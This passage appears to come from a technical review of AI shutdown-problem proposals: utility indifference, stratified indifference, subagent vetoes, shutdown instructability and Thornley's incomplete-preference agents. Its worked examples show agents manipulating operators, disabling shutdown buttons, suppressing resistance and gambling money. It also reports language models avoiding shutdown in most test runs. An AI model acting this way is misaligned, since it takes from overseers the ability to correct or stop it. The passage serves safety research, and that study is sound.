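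Something similar happens when the button goes down. The chance that nobody pushed it is then only about 0.9%, but the agent acts as if the chance were 90%. It still follows Ub, but it plans its shutdown as if people probably didn't ask for one and may try to restart it. If Ub gives a low score to being restarted, the agent has a reason to stop them.

A penalty for manipulation in Ua would still count after t, and in this example any penalty above 5 would be enough. Soares and colleagues reject such penalties as a general approach because the agent would still benefit if people complied, so it would search for ways to influence them that the designer's definition of manipulation doesn't cover. They think it is a mistake to build a system that runs this search, even if the search fails. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract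 the heating coil.

The obvious alternative is to tell people not to use bombs if the button fails. If the agent were certain they would obey, it would expect 100 without manipulation and 97 with it, so it would leave them alone. But if it thinks there is a 40% chance that somebody would attack anyway after a failed push, it expects only 96.8 without manipulation, so manipulation is again better. If manipulation lowers expected utility by only 0.1, a 2% chance of such an attack is enough to make it the better choice.

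The instruction would also apply to failures unrelated to the die. From the outside, a corroded contact looks the same as X = a, so people who followed the instruction would be left with a running agent and no way to stop it. Taylor calls this solution "both brittle and unrealistic".

Taylor traces both problems to the agent ignoring the cases where X = ∅. Those cases make up 99.8% of the probability in these examples, and they are the only ones in which the button moves because someone pushes it. The agent considers only the remaining cases, where people's intentions have no connection with the button. Arbital records a similar suspicion that Olah and Taylor's rule may go wrong because it gives the actual world little or no probability.

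The figures support this diagnosis. Suppressing resistance is itself a bet on a failed push. It saves 80 with probability 0.0001, so an agent that counted every case would give up at most 0.008 for it in advance. Taylor's agent gives up as much as 8, which is 1,000 times too much, and it overvalues the ticket by the same factor. However, ignoring X = ∅ explains only part of the problem. An ordinary Ua maximiser that saw somebody push the button without effect would know that the button had failed, and would give up as much as 80 to avoid the bombs.

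Taylor suggests it would be better to achieve indifference without using either a causal counterfactual or a rare event that simulates one, but is quite unsure whether that is possible.

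## Choosing a repair: later designs put to the same tests

Taylor's agent goes wrong because it plans for a world in which people push the button and nothing happens. Armstrong had a similar complaint about indifference methods in general, and he proposed a scheme in which the agent doesn't plan for such worlds.

### Scoring by what people would have chosen

Armstrong objects that an indifferent AI treats a world where people change its goal as equivalent to one where they try to change it and fail. The second world is an odd one to optimise for. The people in it are trying again, looking for other ways to shut the AI down, and panicking because something extremely unlikely has just happened. His preferred method, stratified indifference, would make the AI indifferent between people choosing one goal and people choosing another.

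His example is an AI that will serve one of two utility functions, u or v, with people equally likely to choose either. The AI also holds a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning. If it wins, it can raise whichever function people chose to 1. Otherwise u stays at 0 and v at 0.5. If the AI leaves people alone, it expects 0.1 when they choose u and 0.55 when they choose v, an average of 0.325. Forcing them to choose v would give it 0.55, so it has a motive to interfere. A compensating reward removes that motive, but the AI can then manage the news, as in the coin example, by arranging for people to choose u exactly when the ticket wins. Since u is now worth 1 whenever people choose it, a reward that raises v to match gives the AI an expected score of 1.

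Stratified indifference scores what actually happens by the utility function people would have chosen if the AI had taken some default action, such as doing nothing. In the half of cases where people would have chosen u, rigging the choice still gives the AI 0.1. In the other half, rigging gives it 0.5 instead of 0.55, because a winning AI now spends the prize on u. The total falls to 0.3, so the AI leaves the choice alone. Forcing people to choose v scores only 0.275.

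Armstrong doesn't apply Taylor's tests, but his formula implies the answers. The agent weights every case by its real probability, so it values the ticket on a failed push at 0.0001 and won't overpay. Suppose the designer defines people's choice by whether they push rather than by whether the button moves. Then, if people who would have pushed anyway find the button broken, the agent is already following Ub and has no reason to suppress their resistance.

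The agent fails when people push the button because of something it did. If nobody would shut down an idle machine, the agent scores everything by Ua. Suppose its work alarms people enough that they push the button one time in ten, undisturbed work is worth 100 under Ua, and being shut down partway is worth 20. The agent then expects 92 if it leaves the button alone. If disabling the button reduces the value of undisturbed work by 3, the agent expects 97 from doing so, and it disables the button. A commenter on Armstrong's post reaches a similar conclusion, that the AI would try to work out whether people are impatient enough to shut down an AI that does nothing, and would sometimes ignore the actual signal. Armstrong accepts that the agent has no particular desire to keep the mechanism by which people choose. His scheme passes both of Taylor's tests, but the button is least reliable when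 the agent's own behaviour is the problem.

### Two subagents with a veto

John Wentworth and David Lorell's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024) uses do() again. Their AI contains two subagents, both expected utility maximisers, which must agree on every action. If either vetoes, the AI takes a default action. One subagent maximises Ua under do(not B) and the other maximises Ub under do(B). Taylor's formula uses the same two quantities, but the proposal replaces the weight q with bargaining between the subagents. Tom Everitt noted the close relation to Taylor's scheme in a comment under the post.

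The first of Wentworth and Lorell's three claims is that the subagents will bet all their influence on the button. One subagent acts as though the button will certainly stay up, so it expects to lose nothing by promising the other full control if the button goes down. The other acts as though the button will certainly go down, so it promises the first full control if the button stays up. Once the button's state is known, the AI therefore follows either Ua alone or Ub alone.

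They next claim that, until then, any action the AI takes must be at least as good as the default for both subagents. The second subagent would normally veto a successor that pursued only Ua. In the construction example, Taylor's agent leaves out the halting code at q = 0.99. The second subagent would veto that omission if the default were worth more than 10 to it and it got nothing in return.

Wentworth and Lorell are least sure of the third claim, that the AI won't manipulate the button because neither subagent acts as though anything can affect it. One commenter objected that the subagents might agree to keep the button up if the AI won a lottery. The commenter had conditioned on the button's state instead of intervening on it, and withdrew the objection when somebody pointed this out. Wentworth and Lorell themselves worry that bets with outsiders, who see the button as an ordinary object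 with causes, might give the AI a reason to influence it.

According to another commenter, Jessica Taylor ("jessicata" on the forum) pointed out that this AI would lose money on bad bets too. The veto gives little protection. With the same odds as before, the first subagent values the ticket on a failed push at 0.10, and if Ub ignores money, the second has no reason to object. If Ub values money, the bookmaker can add another ticket, which pays 1 if nobody pushes and the button goes down anyway. The second subagent values that ticket at 0.90. Both will then agree to pay 0.09 for a pair of tickets worth 0.001.

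A reply to Taylor suggests adding a third subagent that doesn't care what the AI does and only tries to make money on the AI's internal betting market, using ordinary beliefs. This should make the AI's odds match reality again. The reply doesn't settle whether the new subagent would also give the AI a reason to influence the button. Audere's impossibility proof suggests that it might, because if the repaired AI has no circular preferences and always bets sanely, it must violate weak indifference somewhere.

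The design doesn't remove the motive to suppress resistance either. With the earlier figures, the first subagent still gains 5 by manipulating people in advance. The second can veto this if Ub penalises manipulation, but the first can offer it something in return for its consent. If the button stays up, the first subagent no longer needs that consent, because it then controls the AI.

The proposal also gives the AI no reason to keep the button working or its operators alive. One commenter adds that both subagents depend entirely on an accurate reading of the button, which people could spoil by cutting a wire or standing in front of the camera. A sealed vault with sensors and no people inside would therefore suit both subagents well.

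### What indifference can guarantee

Carey and Everitt approach the problem by defining what a designer should try to prove. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** the agent is certain to shut down if a person asks it to, including in situations where nobody would in fact have asked.
- **Vigilance:** the agent's behaviour leaves people able and willing to ask for shutdown whenever, on the information they have, letting it continue would be worse.
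- **Caution:** shutting the agent down leaves people no worse off, on average, than a neutral level of zero.

The caution condition prevents an agent from making itself so indispensable that even a vigilant person would never ask it to stop. Together the conditions guarantee that people's expected utility is at least zero. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the person asks the agent to stop and it does, so the result is at least as good as always shutting down.

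For the conditional scheme, Carey and Everitt prove only a weaker property, with obedience limited to requests that actually occur. The proof rests on the strong assumptions that the agent can still shut down whatever it does first, that shutdown is always harmless, and that there is always some chance of a request and some chance of none. They prove a stronger result for Taylor's scheme, which they call causal indifference. The agent is fully shutdown instructable if the penalty for failing to shut down is large enough, at least one obedient policy exists, and the highest-scoring policies are cautious and preserve vigilance.

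Both results assume vigilance instead of deriving it, and Carey and Everitt give an example where the assumption fails. People are equally likely to want the agent to shut down or to continue. They ask for what they want unless the agent manipulates them, in which case they may fail to ask for a shutdown they want. Manipulation raises the agent's score under its normal goal, so both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate people and then obey whatever request they make. People's expected utility is then −1/4, whereas shutting down would have given them 0. Indifference removes the motive to manipulate people in order to change their request, but an agent may still manipulate them for other reasons and do the same damage.

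Carey and Everitt don't examine bets or failed pushes, but their version of the scheme intervenes on the person's request, while Taylor's intervenes on the button. If the intervention prevents the request, nobody pushes a button that doesn't work, so Taylor's ticket becomes worthless to the agent. The same problem arises one step earlier, though, because a bookmaker could sell a ticket that pays 1 if people decide to shut the agent down and then don't ask. This almost never happens, but if people make that decision one time in ten, the agent will pay up to 0.10. It also has a reason to win those people over in advance, since they would probably try something else if they found that they hadn't asked.

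Carey and Everitt's own algorithm maximises any chosen utility function subject to the three conditions. It uses real probabilities, so it shouldn't buy either ticket, and it can't manipulate people out of asking for a shutdown they need. But vigilance and caution are defined in terms of people's true utility function, and Carey and Everitt admit that a designer who had this function could simply have the agent maximise it.

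### Preferences only between lives of equal length

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems suggesting that agents satisfying some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent a button press, even at a cost. Thorstad lists the six assumptions behind the first theorem:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
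- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects.
- It doesn't care about moving probability between prospects that it ranks equally.
- It plans by predicting its later choices and working backwards.
- It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has interfered with the button.

If such an agent prefers what it expects with the button up to what it expects with the button down, it will reliably try to prevent a press, and if it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause one. An exactly indifferent agent would leave the button alone, but the slightest change in either prospect would end its indifference, as with the shutdown value of exactly 80 in the naive combination.

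Thornley gives up the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. Somebody might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent would then have no preference between a short life and a long one, however good or bad either is.

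With some further conditions, Thornley shows that such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. In one example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it:

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

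An ordinary maximiser resists. Thornley's agent allows shutdown because resisting costs it a paperclip at either length.

Thornley's agent considers what is likely *given* each length, whereas Taylor's considers what would happen under an intervention, and this changes the results of both tests. If the button stayed up, people almost certainly didn't push it, so Thornley's agent values the ticket on a failed push at about 0.0001. It would also give up less than 0.01 to suppress resistance in advance, compared with 8 for Taylor's agent. After a push that visibly failed, though, it would have a strong reason to stop people from attacking. Thornley counts only the receipt of a particular signal as shutdown so that a robot will still try to avoid being hit by a car, but this means it will also try to avoid being bombed.

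This design also leads to bad bets, though in a different form. In Thornley's example, an agent that wants to increase its user's bank balance can earn $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of early shutdown. If it avoids early shutdown, it adds another $100 either way. Honest work adds $100 on average and theft adds $3, but the agent steals because, whether shutdown comes early or late, theft adds $1 more than honest work would. As in Audere's proof, the agent can't always bet sanely because it satisfies weak indifference, with the length of its run as the event.

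Thornley replies that any agent that isn't fully aligned will sometimes make choices people dislike, and that this one at least lets them shut it down. They can then retrain it to care about theft. That is a good answer if the first mistake is tolerable, but retraining won't recover money the agent has already gambled away.

Thornley also acknowledges that the agent manages the news. Suppose it will earn an extra $3 if it gets good news and avoids early shutdown. Building a robot beforehand that resists shutdown only after good news raises its expected earnings given a late shutdown from $2.50 to $3.33. Its earnings given an early shutdown stay at $2, so it builds the robot.

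Thornley expects this to cause little trouble in practice. The agent has to commit itself before the news arrives, because afterwards it only loses by resisting. Building the robot also takes resources, and if it costs $1, the agent doesn't build it. The cheapest way to build one is likely to be conspicuous, so people could step in. If the agent can commit itself cheaply and secretly, Thornley expects it mostly to arrange its own shutdown after anything but the best news.

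The argument from cost depends on the stakes. An agent that weights the two lengths equally will pay up to about $0.42 for the robot if good news is worth $3, and up to about $417,000 if good news is worth $3 million.

### Training for neutrality

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) presents DReST, a reward function for training such agents. It gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. The agent can't observe or remember which lengths it chose before, so it does best by choosing at random.

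Thorstad describes a 2026 experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues used DReST to train deep reinforcement learning agents in small grid worlds. An agent moves around collecting coins and can step on a button that delays its shutdown. The experimenters measured neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when the agent chooses every available length of life equally often. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects divided by the most it could have collected in a life of that length. The agents came close to the maximum on both.

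In one of Thorstad's examples, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. A conventionally trained agent tends to press it and collect both coins, while a DReST agent divides its choices between the two lengths. There is no upper limit on how many coins an agent could forgo this way. If the short game offered one coin and the long game a hundred, a neutral agent would average 50.5 coins and still get the maximum usefulness score. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The grid worlds Thorstad describes also have no bookmaker and no way for the agent to commit itself before it receives news, so they don't test the failures the theory predicts.

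### Do the failures apply to trained systems?

All these analyses assume agents with stable preferences, and Thorstad doubts that Thornley's assumptions fit trained systems. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI that cares about people's wishes might likewise prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop. Such an agent would care whether it had interfered with the button after being asked to stop, which contradicts the last of the six assumptions.

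Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. These models don't seem to be maximising a fixed utility function, because their behaviour depends so much on how the prompt is worded.

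One reply is that the theorems concern an agent's choices, not how it works internally. Thornley says an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses the first, so a trained network can satisfy the conditions without containing a utility function. Thornley also expects training to push agents towards some of the conditions, because an agent that spends resources on things its user doesn't value is performing badly, and its trainers will correct it.

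This reply supports applying the general theorems to capable trained systems, but it doesn't show that those systems will share the faults of Taylor's agent. Those faults come from a scoring rule that leaves out every case in which the button works, and ordinary training has no such rule. A designer could introduce one by putting Taylor's die into the training environment and rewarding only the episodes in which a hidden mechanism moved the button. The better the system learned from those rewards, the more it would pay for the bookmaker's ticket.
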